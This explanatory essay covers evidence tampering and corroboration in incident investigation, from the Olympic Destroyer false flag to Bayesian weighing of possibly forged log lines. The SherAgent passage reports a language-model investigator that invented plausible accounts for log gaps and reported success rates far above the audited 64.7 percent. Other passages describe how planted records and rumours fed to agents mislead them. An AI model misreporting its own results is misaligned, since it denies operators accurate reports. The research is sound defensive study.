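Security companies soon found conflicting clues about who was responsible, as Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* recounts. One saw links to Chinese groups, and others saw similarities to Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. A news report blamed Russian military spies. Microsoft said the software used a particular method of breaking into computers, then withdrew the statement. As early as 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that such a mixture of clues might be a false flag, meaning evidence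 planted to blame someone else.

The strongest clue was in the component that erased files. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden list called the "Rich header" to the programs they build, which records the tools and versions used. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the component's Rich header exactly matched one from earlier Lazarus software and no other file they knew of.

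Other evidence made some of the researchers doubt the match. Lazarus normally protected its software with passwords of more than 30 characters, but Olympic Destroyer used "123". North Korea also had little apparent motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony. The researchers therefore checked the header against the program itself.

Securelist reports that the program's header indicated it was built with Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and its startup code was code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A program built from the same code with the 2010 tools had a completely different header. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus's software.

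The forger could write anything in the header, so an exact match was weak evidence about who built the program. The startup code was harder to fake because it came from the build tools. A forger who had actually used Visual Studio 6 would have passed this check.

The researchers also found a later version of the component with an apparently genuine header. This version was timestamped less than two hours after the attack began and no longer waited an hour before shutting computers down. They concluded that the attackers had been in a hurry and had forgotten to add the false header. The timestamp could also be false, but it fits the other evidence.

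Showing that the header was forged did not reveal who had forged it. Securelist considered whether Lazarus might have planted the copied header itself, as a forgery that only very skilled researchers could expose. It thought this unlikely because attackers can't easily judge how skilled researchers are, so such a complicated plan might well have failed. In October 2020, the British government publicly blamed Russia for cyber attacks on the Games, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites.

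### Formal models of tampering

The checks so far depend on an investigator noticing that something is wrong. Neale and colleagues try to make the task more systematic by defining the traces of an action as the records it adds:

traces of an action = records after the action − records before it

An intruder who deletes evidence may remove all or only some of the traces of an earlier action, and the deletion may or may not leave traces of its own. This gives four cases:

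| | All traces of the earlier action removed | Some traces left |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion leaves no trace** | Nothing to find | An incomplete set of traces |
| **Deletion leaves a trace** | Traces of the deletion | Traces of the deletion and an incomplete set of traces |

No analysis of the records can reveal a deletion in the top-left case, as with Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's non-observable faults. Neale and colleagues expect such a deletion to be hard to carry out on a desktop computer, which records the same action in many places, but perhaps easier on a simple device such as an electronic lock.

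They extend the approach to other kinds of tampering, such as switching off a log in advance, and identify six signs. These are traces of the tampering, incomplete sets of traces, unusually few records, badly formed records, records that make no sense in context, and evidence of a known method of disguise such as encryption. An expert still has to turn the signs into tests for each system. The researchers have not automated the method or measured how often it is wrong.

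Earlier formal methods tried to prove which sequence of events had happened by searching all possible states of a computer, but even simple real systems have too many states to search. Another approach compares pieces of data that ought to agree, but *Analysis of Evidence Using Formal Event Reconstruction* (2013) notes that on a home computer with little logging, an attacker could forge or remove all of it.

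Contradictions are also a problem for ordinary logic, because two contradictory statements allow a reasoner to prove anything. An investigator would have to know which records are false and remove them before starting. Argumentation systems can keep false records in the evidence because they treat each record as the basis of an argument that other arguments can defeat. For Olympic Destroyer, the matching header supports the conclusion that Lazarus built the software. The 2010 startup code supports a counterargument that somebody copied the header, and this defeats the first argument.

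*An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) presents a prototype of this kind. It shows the analyst the rules and evidence behind each answer and suggests missing evidence that might open other lines of investigation. But the argument from the forged header will stand unless someone has supplied both the fact about the startup code and a rule that makes it relevant.

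### Filling gaps with a language model

Investigators often have to work out what happened during a gap in the records. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 security alerts at a large internet company and found that missing log data was one of the main reasons investigations failed. The company was already using a language model to investigate, and the model often filled the gaps with plausible but false accounts. Its self-reported success rate was much higher than the 64.7 percent that a manual audit found.

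Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HunterAgent*, tried to keep a model's ability to suggest explanations without relying on it to judge them. Their system, published in May 2026, starts from an alert and tries to build a chain of events to another known point in the attack:

1. A language model looks at the activity near the gap and at similar known attacks, and proposes a missing event, such as a program opening a network connection. It cannot invent identifiers such as a file's internal number.
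2. A fixed program rejects proposals that are badly formed, such as a connection to a port number that doesn't exist.
3. The fixed program looks for a matching event in the surviving records. For a network connection, both addresses, both port numbers and the protocol have to match exactly, and the times must be close.
4. If there is a match, the system accepts the link as verified. If not, it gives the link a cost, which rises if the event is unlike known attacks or if the delay before it is unusually long. It rejects any event that comes before its own cause.
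5. The system adds up the costs along each chain and drops chains that exceed a budget. If it runs out of chains, it reports "insufficient evidence".

The budget grows with the number of unmatched links:

maximum total cost = *B* × (1 + 0.25 × number of unmatched links)

To set *B*, the researchers removed single links from records of harmless activity and measured the cost of restoring them. They made *B* large enough to cover 99 percent of these cases, which was 3.9 for one dataset. If each unmatched link adds 2.5, a chain with two has a cost of 5, within its limit of 5.85. A third raises the cost to 7.5 but the limit only to about 6.8, so the system drops the chain. Unmatched links within the limit appear in the final report as leads, separate from the verified links.

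Zhao and colleagues tested the system on three public collections of attack records: DARPA TC E3 (14 attacks), DARPA OpTC (11) and ATLAS (10). They removed or altered some of the records to imitate intruders hiding their tracks. They also had two teams carry out 40 attacks on a test network of 28 machines, hiding their tracks as they went. A separate monitor, hidden from the investigating systems, recorded what really happened.

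With 30 percent of the logs suppressed on the test network, 6.4 percent of HunterAgent's paths contained something physically impossible, such as a program running before its file was complete. The figure was 61.5 percent for an unconstrained agent with the same model and equivalent search tools. It was 28.6 percent when the model criticized its own proposals instead of having the fixed program check them, so the program accounted for much of the difference.

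A possible path can still be false, so precision, the share of reported links that were real, is a stricter measure. HunterAgent's precision was 91.3 percent, so about one in eleven of the links it reported was false. The unconstrained agent's precision was 46.2 percent. Recall, the share of real links that the system found, was 82.7 percent for HunterAgent and 78.4 percent for the unconstrained agent.

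The researchers used DARPA OpTC to see what happened as an intruder removed more records or planted false ones:

| Condition | Precision | Recall | Impossible paths | Halted for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of logs removed | 93.1% | 88.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 30% removed | 90.4% | 81.5% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| 50% removed | 87.2% | 59.8% | 9.9% | 70.1% |
| 70% removed | 84.0% | 27.3% | 12.4% | 95.7% |
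| 30% removed, false network records added | 81.7% | 80.4% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

With 70 percent of the logs missing, the system found only about a quarter of the real links, but it halted in nearly every case, and most of what it reported was true. An engineer can act on that result by looking for more evidence.

Planted records did more damage to precision. The intruder in this test knew how the system worked and added false network records equal to 5 percent of a day's traffic records. Precision fell from 90.4 to 81.7 percent and the share of impossible paths doubled, but the system halted only slightly more often than before. The budget offers little protection here because it counts only unmatched links, and the system labels a false link verified if it matches a planted record.

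These tests used GPT-4o and other models from 2024. A current model might propose better links, and a current unconstrained agent might invent fewer impossible ones. But even with a better model, the fixed program would accept a planted record that matches.

HunterAgent also needs at least one surviving source of records that the intruder does not control. If the intruder erases every source, the system should halt. If the intruder can write to every source, they can plant consistent records, and matching those records will only confirm the false account.

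## Telling independent corroboration from repetition

When several records support a claim, the number of evidence roots matters, meaning the original observations that the records come from. People often count the records without asking where they came from. The engineer's three dashboards agree, but they share one collector, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate instruments would be.

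### Why weak witnesses can be convincing together

Philosophers usually discuss this problem in terms of witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that fairly unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable if they tell it independently (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). There are so many possible false stories that two mistaken witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one.

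Suppose one of 100 people committed a robbery, and each is equally likely to have done it. Each witness names the right person 30 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names John, the probability that John did it is 0.3. If a second witness independently names John too, the probability rises to about 0.95, even though each witness is wrong more often than right.

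This calculation assumes that the witnesses' reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know who did it, learning one report doesn't help you predict the other. If the second witness repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 0.3. The evidence is even weaker if every mistaken witness has heard a rumor that it was John and names him. Both witnesses will then name an innocent John 49 percent of the time, so their agreement raises the probability of his guilt only from 1 percent to about 2 percent. An adversary can exploit this by giving several sources the same false story.

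Each report also has to be worth something by itself. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement between independent witnesses could make a claim credible even if no single witness had any credibility, which Lewis had denied. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) takes up this debate, and the encyclopedia credits Olsson with a proof that Lewis was right, given conditional independence. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, and a worthless report has a ratio of 1, so any number of worthless reports has a combined ratio of 1. Michael Huemer, who had published an earlier version of the proof, later rejected its definitions of independence and lack of credibility, but his own definitions are much less widely used.

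Olsson also points out that a well-composed novel can be more coherent than reality. A carefully forged set of records can be too.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied the same problem for repeated readings from instruments. A second reading from the same thermometer can rule out a momentary glitch, but not a bad calibration. Gardiner (2023), in *Corroboration*, argues that corroboration in general rules out remaining ways of being wrong, rather than simply raising a probability. This suggests asking which errors a new record would rule out. A backup copy of the checkout's error log, for example, would rule out damage to the original file, but not a false line that a customer had planted.

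### Two matching reports with different meanings

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that it is not always possible to tell from reports alone whether they are independent. In a Sybil attack, one participant in a network pretends to be many. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it looks like further support but adds no information beyond the reports already available.

The proof uses a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start. Two reports answer yes, and each has probability *p* of being correct.

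- If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, so the probability of yes is *p*.
- If the reports are independent, both are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². The probability of yes is therefore *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

With *p* = 0.7, two matching reports justify a probability of 0.70 if one is a copy of the other and 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.845, if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. The best compromise is about 0.772, which is off by about 0.072 either way, and choosing answers at random does no better. The gap grows with more reports. Five matching reports justify a probability of 0.70 if four are copies and about 0.986 if all five are independent.

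An AI system can create such copies without any adversary. It might send one document to several agents or pass one agent's summary to another. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that read a shared feed. The agents accepted a rumor more than half the time, even when the system took a majority vote or had their conclusions reviewed by a judge with access to the original material.

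Larger groups have the same problem. A classical theorem about juries shows that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, if the jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not. Dietrich and List (2004, cited by Bara) showed that this guarantee can fail when all the jurors rely on the same body of evidence, because misleading evidence will lead even excellent jurors to the same wrong verdict.

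### What 16 reports from one root are worth

Counting every group of related reports as a single report can also be a mistake. Suppose 16 people each read the same gauge. The gauge's error, which all 16 readings share, has a variance of 1. Each person adds an independent error with a variance of 2, so a single reading has a total variance of 3.

Averaging the 16 readings reduces the personal errors but not the gauge's error, so the variance of the average is 1 + 2/16, or 1.125. If each person had used a different gauge, all the errors would have been independent, and the average of *k* readings would have had variance 3/*k*. Setting 3/*k* equal to 1.125 shows that the 16 readings of one gauge are worth about 2.7 independent readings.

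The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let ρ be the share of a report's error variance that comes from the common root, which is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. If one report has variance *v*, the average of *m* reports has variance *v*(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*). Setting this equal to *v*/*k* gives

*k* = *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

With ρ = 0.33, 16 reports count as 16 / 5.95, or about 2.7, independent reports. Doubling the number of reports to 32 raises this only to about 2.8, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3. The reports are fully independent if ρ is 0 and count as a single report if ρ is 1.

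Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s. It is exact when the errors are normally distributed, have equal variances and are equally correlated, but approximate for yes-or-no reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the exact value for a simple yes-or-no case. Three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were worth about 1.7 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.9.

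The three dashboards in the checkout case display the same count from the same collector, so their correlation is 1 and together they provide only as much evidence as one. Suppose a dashboard shows a jump in 90 percent of real connection failures and 10 percent of the time when nothing is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the engineer starts from even odds, three independent dashboards would give odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, and a probability of about 0.999 that connections are failing. With one collector, the odds are 9 and the probability is 0.9. The remaining 10 percent is the chance that the collector is wrong, and more dashboards using that collector won't reduce it. Trying a connection herself would give the engineer a second evidence root.

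### Overconfidence from repeated reports

Bara tested what happens when a system ignores shared roots. A small language model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's revenue by combining three figures. The figures in each memo added up to close to, but not exactly, the company's true revenue. The memo was therefore the evidence root, and its error affected every estimate based on it. On 100 trial companies, ρ was 0.33.

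For another 300 companies, Bara combined between 1 and 32 estimates from a single memo and calculated a range meant to contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. When Bara treated the estimates as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94.0 percent of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3 percent with 32. The extra estimates made the range much narrower without moving its center much closer to the true revenue.

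The overconfidence came from the shared memo rather than the number of estimates. With 16 estimates from one memo, the figure was 40 percent. With 16 estimates from separate memos, it was 92.7 percent, the same as for a method that had data on which estimates shared a memo.

Correcting for the shared memo helped, but the corrected ranges still contained the true revenue only 85 to 94 percent of the time. The model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read a memo, and Bara put the correlation between those reading errors at 0.72. Together with the memo's own error, this raises the total correlation to about 0.81, so 16 estimates are worth only about 1.2 independent ones instead of 2.7. Allowing for this brought that figure back to between 94 and 95 percent of the time. Bara tried this second correction after the first fell short, but set its size using only the trial companies.

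These results come from one small model and artificial memos, so the exact numbers probably won't apply to logs. Still, an engineer who has one agent read the same log 16 times will probably learn little from the last 15 readings.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide

A system that doesn't know where its reports came from might try to find copies by comparing their wording. Bara tested this on sets of four reports that either shared one memo or had a memo each. A program gave the reports explanations in either similar or different wording. A filter then grouped reports with similar explanations and counted each group as one source.

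Rewording the reports changed the average number of groups by 1.4. Increasing the number of real roots from one to four changed it by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. At every setting, the filter either merged at least 84 percent of the unrelated reports with similar wording or separated at least 84 percent of the related reports with different wording. Bara designed the wording to be misleading, so the test shows that such a filter can fail badly, but not how often it does in practice.

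Comparing texts for similarity can reveal shared origins in easier material. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) restated one marketing brief in several styles. Programs that look for near-identical text missed every connection, but a program that compares meanings correctly separated these texts from texts with independent sources. However, the researchers had written all the texts to fixed templates. They also prove that text alone can always reveal shared origins only if identical texts never come from different arrangements of sources, a condition that fails when an adversary can copy an honest report.

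Rewording can also make repetition more persuasive. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted claims about invented people 76 percent of the time when it saw three identical reports and 100 percent of the time when the three were worded differently.

### The same words in more records

Liu and colleagues also found that the number of records can affect a language model's answer even when the words stay the same. They gave four small open models questions with evidence on both sides, presenting the same 160 words from a single source, in the same order, as either one record or four. With four records, the models gave the answer those words supported a probability 10 to 33 percentage points higher. Putting text from four sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

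Part of the effect may have come from the extra headings and labels that four records need. In a stricter test, both versions had six records and the same total length, and the researchers changed only whether the text filled one record or four. The effect went in the same direction in all 16 comparisons but was much smaller, ranging from less than 1 point to about 13.

The results for the marketing texts were less consistent. Splitting them into four records increased their influence on three models but reduced it on the fourth. Also, when the texts came from independent sources, using four records instead of one raised their influence on one model by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 points in the reverse order. Engineers therefore can't correct for the number of records with a fixed adjustment. A tool that splits one service's log into four pieces and leaves another's whole may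 change the diagnosis, and the engineer may not know in which direction.

### Meeting the same evidence again

An agent that searches for its own evidence may reach one observation by several routes. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks of linked evidence. Five paths led either to five separate studies or to different parts of a single study, such as its results, its conclusions or one of its tables. The evidence was worded identically in both cases. The table gives four models' average confidence in 200 invented claims.

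| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B responded to one study repeated five times almost as it did to five separate studies. The confidence of Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini rose only when the studies were separate. But when the researchers asked Qwen3-8B to count its sources, it output five when there was only one. So a model's count of its sources is not a reliable guide to how it weighed them.

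Wang and colleagues then let the models explore the networks for up to six steps. Adding paths to a supporting study raised the share of steps that each of the four models spent revisiting evidence by 6 to 39 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 62 points and Qwen3-4B's by 11, while the other two models became more accurate. An intruder might be able to waste an agent's time with such repetition, even without convincing it.

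### Recognizing a shared origin but counting it twice

One clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of particular patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat these papers as independent studies. For the migraine drug erenumab, for example, they started with the main report of the STRIVE trial, then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

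When asked which addition came from an independent study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three treatments. But when asked in separate sessions to weigh the combined evidence, it marked a later paper from the same trial as the first as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each treatment. It did not make this mistake when the second paper was an exact repeat of the first.

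The researchers told the models to group papers by trial before weighing them. For two further treatments, this reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, continued to make the error every time.

Repeated attempts on the same text are not separate cases, so five treatments are too few to show how common the problem is, and OpenAI has since released newer models. But the result is a reason not to rely on a simple check, because an agent that correctly answers "do these two alerts come from the same sensor?" may still count them as separate evidence when it makes its diagnosis.

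### Counting each source once

Telling a model to count each source only once is right for exact copies, but it wastes evidence when reports from one source have partly independent errors. Shao and colleagues measured this loss by giving models six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being correct. They also told the models how strongly reports from the same source were correlated, so each question had an exact right answer.

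When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which took their probabilities from almost exactly right to typically off by about 0.2. The instruction also made a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, less accurate when the errors were independent, but it helped that model about as much when the reports were exact copies.

The two stronger models handled the evidence well without a rule because the researchers had given them the correlation. In a real investigation, investigators have to estimate it, and a wrong estimate can make them overconfident or lead them to discount useful evidence.

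A program can also remove the repetition by merging all the paths to the same study before the model sees them. When Wang and colleagues tried this, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the invented claims rose from about 43 to 83 percent, while telling the model to count distinct origins made no difference. On real scientific claims, merging the paths lowered its accuracy by about 17 points. The researchers also trained the model to avoid repeats, which raised its accuracy on the invented claims to 87 percent but taught it to stop searching early. In networks with six separate studies, it found only about a third of them, compared with more than four-fifths before the training.

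Training can also teach a model to ignore reports that merely repeat old evidence. Engineers who combine estimates across a network call the unnoticed reuse of information "data incest". In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which a model's own conclusions return to it as new reports. After ordinary training on example questions, eight such reports shifted two small models' answers as much as moving a probability from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.75, although no new evidence had arrived. Training the models to give the same answer whenever the underlying evidence was the same reduced the shift by about 90 percent. The models also responded more accurately to new evidence. Every report in these tests came with a correct description of its origin, which an engineer investigating an attack usually doesn't have.

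### What provenance labels can and cannot fix

According to *LaunderBench* (2026), expert fact-checkers trace a repeated claim back to its origin instead of counting the pages that support it. Provenance labels let software do similar tracing. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule for AI agents that keep long-term records, under which two records count as independent only if each has at least one known root and they share none. The rule catches summaries and rewordings of one document, however different they look. It also treats records with no known root as unconfirmed, which is sensible when someone may have planted them.

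The adversary may be the one who writes the labels, though. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence even when nothing in the text proved the claim. If the label is part of the text, anyone who can write the text can give it a more impressive source. Bara adds that giving more weight to independent evidence rewards people for hiding that they copied. The engineer therefore needs to ask who could have written each label, just as she would for any other field. A digital signature proves who attached a label, but not that the label lists every source.

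Even complete and honest labels may not show a shared cause. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a model that writes a procedure for an AI agent, creates test examples for it and then judges the results. If the model has misunderstood the goal, its favorable judgments will all repeat that misunderstanding. Agents that run the same model may also make the same errors, even when they read completely different records.

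In the checkout case, suppose the checkout server and the database server each log that the certificate has expired. The entries come from separate programs on separate machines, so a provenance check would find two roots. But the entries could have a hidden common cause if both machines set their clocks from the same time service. If someone has moved that clock forward by a year, both servers, though working correctly, will log a valid certificate as expired. The engineer could discover this by comparing the expiry date with the date on her phone, which doesn't use that service.

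An investigator can't always find out how her sources are connected. Engineers who combine measurements with unknown correlations often use covariance intersection, which gives up some precision to avoid overconfidence. For a few reports, she can calculate the probability twice, once as if they were copies and once as if they were independent. Two matching reports with an accuracy of 0.7 give 0.70 if they are copies and 0.845 if they are independent. If she needs a probability of 0.6 to act, she can act without knowing whether one report is a copy. If she needs 0.8, she has to find out first or get evidence from a source that she knows is separate.

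## Deciding how far a doubtful record should change the diagnosis

The engineer's first calculation raised the probability of an expired certificate from 0.2 to about 0.96 because of one log line. She now knows that a customer might have written that line through a delivery note. She can use Bayes' rule to give the line partial weight, but she has to estimate how likely forgery is and what a forger would write. Ignoring the line would waste evidence that is probably genuine, while trusting it fully would let a customer choose her diagnosis.

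### The likelihood ratio of a possible forgery

Either the checkout program's normal process decided whether the line appeared, or an adversary did. The tampering probability, *a*, is the probability that it was the adversary. Four more numbers describe what each of them would do:

- p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the normal process produces the line if the certificate has expired and if it has not.
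- f₁ and f₀ are the chances that the adversary produces the line in the same two cases.

If the certificate has expired, the total chance of seeing the line is (1 − a)p₁ + a·f₁. Dividing this by the chance of seeing it when the certificate is sound gives

likelihood ratio = [(1 − a)p₁ + a·f₁] / [(1 − a)p₀ + a·f₀]

From past failures, p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.01. An adversary who wants the certificate blamed will write the line every time, so f₁ and f₀ are both 1. The odds before the evidence are still 0.25.

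| Tampering probability | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an expired certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 45 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% |

A 5 percent chance of forgery removes five-sixths of the line's strength as evidence. The normal process would produce a false line in only 1 of every 100 failures, while a forger would produce one in 5 of every 100, so a false line is about five times as likely to come from a forger.

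The formula assumes that forgery is equally likely whether or not the certificate has expired. That isn't quite true here, because one of the rival causes is an outsider provoking the errors. But if the chance of forgery is 0.05 when the certificate is sound and zero when it has expired, the ratio is still about 15. The engineer mainly needs to know how likely a forged line is when the certificate is sound.

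The effect of the line on the diagnosis also depends on the forger's habits. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the log is controlled by an intruder who always wants the wrong diagnosis. The intruder deletes the line if the certificate has expired and plants it if the certificate is sound, so f₁ = 0 and f₀ = 1. The ratio is then 0.45 / 0.505, or about 0.89, so seeing the line *lowers* the probability of an expired certificate from 20 to about 18 percent.

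A customer can't do this, because a delivery note can add a line but can't remove one. If the forger could only add lines, a genuine line would still appear in 90 percent of failures caused by an expired certificate. The ratio would be 0.9 / 0.505, or about 1.8, and the probability would rise to 31 percent.

### The most that one record can prove

In the formula, the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least a·f₀, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/(a·f₀). That limit is 20 if *a* is 0.05 and the forger always writes the line. Making the checkout program more accurate helps little. If it produced a false line once in a million failures instead of once in 100, the ratio would rise only from 15 to 18.

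The same limit applies to honest mistakes. A laboratory may report a false DNA match because two people share a profile or because the laboratory made an error. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, derive a formula that matches the one above when p₁, f₁ and f₀ all equal 1 and the laboratory's error rate replaces *a*. If a coincidental match has a probability of one in a billion, an error rate of one in 10,000 cuts the likelihood ratio from a billion to about 10,000. If the police found the suspect by searching a database and the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, the odds that the sample came from the suspect are then 10 to 1. Without the chance of error, they would have been a million to 1.

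Many American courts required an estimate of how likely a coincidental match was, but none had rejected DNA evidence because it came without an error rate. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa convicted Timothy Durham of rape, partly because of a DNA match, although 11 witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had misread a mixed sample, and later tests cleared him.

In *A defense of Columbo*, D'Agostini (2010) finds a similar limit for testimony. The "lie factor" is the probability that a witness reports an event if it did not happen, divided by the probability that the witness reports it if it did. The report's likelihood ratio can't exceed the inverse of the lie factor, however strong the reported evidence would be if true. Several moderately strong records can therefore provide more evidence than one very strong record. With a lie factor of one in 1,000, a record that would have a likelihood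 ratio of 10 billion if it were certain to be true has a ratio of at most 1,000. Ten records that would each have a ratio of 10, with the same lie factor, lose very little and have a combined ratio of about 9 billion, but only if the ten possible lies are independent.

### Estimating the tampering probability

An estimate of *a* must account for who has access to the record, how hard it would be for them to forge it, and whether they would want to.

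Access depends on the system as well as on the kind of record. Vanini and colleagues score a record from 1 (low concern) to 3 (high concern) on each of seven factors. A Windows log of newly connected devices scores 3 for visibility, permissions and editing software on a computer whose user has full control, but 1 for all three on a company computer that restricts its users. An investigator can use the scores to help decide which of two conflicting records to prefer, but the researchers warn that adding them up is not yet meaningful, so the scores don't give a value for *a*.

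Some of the engineer's records are much harder to fake than others. An adversary can forge the log line by placing one order with a misleading delivery note, but would have to break into the database server to present an old certificate.

Motive is harder to judge. *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* describes a program that checks which countries had the motive and capability for an attack. For the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea, the program pointed to Iran because of its poor relations with the United States. Many people may have a motive, so the engineer should ask more narrowly who would gain if the team blamed the certificate. An attacker could gain if the team then switched off certificate checks to get the shop running again.

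She can then estimate *a* from parts that she can defend separately. If one outage in ten is deliberate, and half of the people who cause deliberate outages would plant a line about the certificate, *a* is 0.05. Both figures are rough, but a colleague can challenge each one, which is harder with a single intuitive number.

Past frequencies are less useful for estimating the chance of forgery than the chance of honest error. Thompson and colleagues report that blind testing, in which analysts don't know that a sample is a test, is thought to be the best source for laboratory error rates. One study estimated that testing each of 150 American laboratories this way twice a year would cost between $450,000 and about $3 million. A company could test its engineers similarly by secretly planting false log lines. This would show how often they believe a forgery, but not how often a real adversary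 will try one. Adversaries choose when to act, so a forgery rate measured during routine outages will be too low on a day when somebody has a lot to gain.

The engineer also has to keep *a*, the probability before she reads the record, separate from the probability that an adversary wrote this particular line, now that it has appeared. If *a* is 0.05, the second probability is about 22 percent. Using 22 percent as *a* in the formula would count the line twice. Thompson and colleagues describe a related mistake, the false positive fallacy, in which people assume that a 1 percent error rate makes 99 percent of reported matches true. With that error rate, if the odds of a match were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, fewer than one in ten reported matches would be true.

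Finding no sign of tampering should lower *a*, but often not by much. Neale and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found 27 published techniques for recognizing tampering, none with a publicly available implementation. If a search that detects half of all forgeries finds nothing, *a* falls from 0.3 to about 0.18.

### When an expected record is missing

The absence of a record has a likelihood ratio too. The engineer replaces each chance of seeing the record with the chance of not seeing it:

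likelihood ratio of absence = [(1 − a)(1 − p₁) + a(1 − f₁)] / [(1 − a)(1 − p₀) + a(1 − f₀)]

Suppose the log contains no line about the certificate. If nobody could have tampered with the log, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.1, and the probability of an expired certificate falls from 20 percent to about 2.5 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that an intruder controls the log and would delete any such line, the ratio is 0.37 / 0.993, or about 0.37, and the probability falls only to 8.5 percent.

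But if the only suspect is a customer who would have added the line, its absence still has a ratio of about 0.1. So when outsiders can add to a record but not delete from it, the engineer can trust a missing line more than a line that is present.

A gap in the log weakens the evidence even if no adversary caused it. If ordinary entries from the same minute are also missing, the logging program may have crashed, and the absence of the certificate line is very weak evidence.

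A weak record can lower the probability of the claim it is meant to support if a stronger record would have been easy to supply. Suppose an administrator says he renewed the certificate and sends a screenshot, although he could just as easily have sent the certificate. If he had renewed it, he would probably have sent the certificate. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that this reasoning can be sound. Psychologists had observed people reasoning this way and had generally explained it as a mistake.

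When evidence is missing, investigators may also be tempted to rely on opinion. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents decided who was to blame, using physical evidence and, in some runs, beliefs already held within the group. As the researchers removed the physical evidence, false accusations rose fifteenfold in the runs with beliefs, while agents in the other runs left the cases unresolved. The beliefs didn't increase the number of correct verdicts at any level of physical evidence.

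### One tampering hypothesis for each author

Suppose the checkout tried to connect several times and logged the certificate line each time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that in honest operation each attempt independently has the same 90 percent or 1 percent chance of producing the line. It would be natural to work out a ratio of 15 for each line and multiply. But this assumes that a separate forger, with a separate 5 percent chance of being at work, is responsible for each line. A customer who can forge one line can forge ten, so all the lines need to share one tampering hypothesis. With *n* lines, the ratio is

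[(1 − a)p₁ⁿ + a] / [(1 − a)p₀ⁿ + a]

The table gives the probability of an expired certificate, with *a* at 0.05.

| Matching lines | A separate forger for each line | One forger for all the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 65.6% |

If the same forger could have written both lines, the second adds almost nothing. The limit of 20 applies to all the records that forger could have written, combined, no matter how many there are.

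One person could have invented all the log lines, so the engineer should calculate one likelihood ratio for all of them together. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) recommends the same for witnesses who tell the same unusual story, though their agreement can strengthen the story if they are independent.

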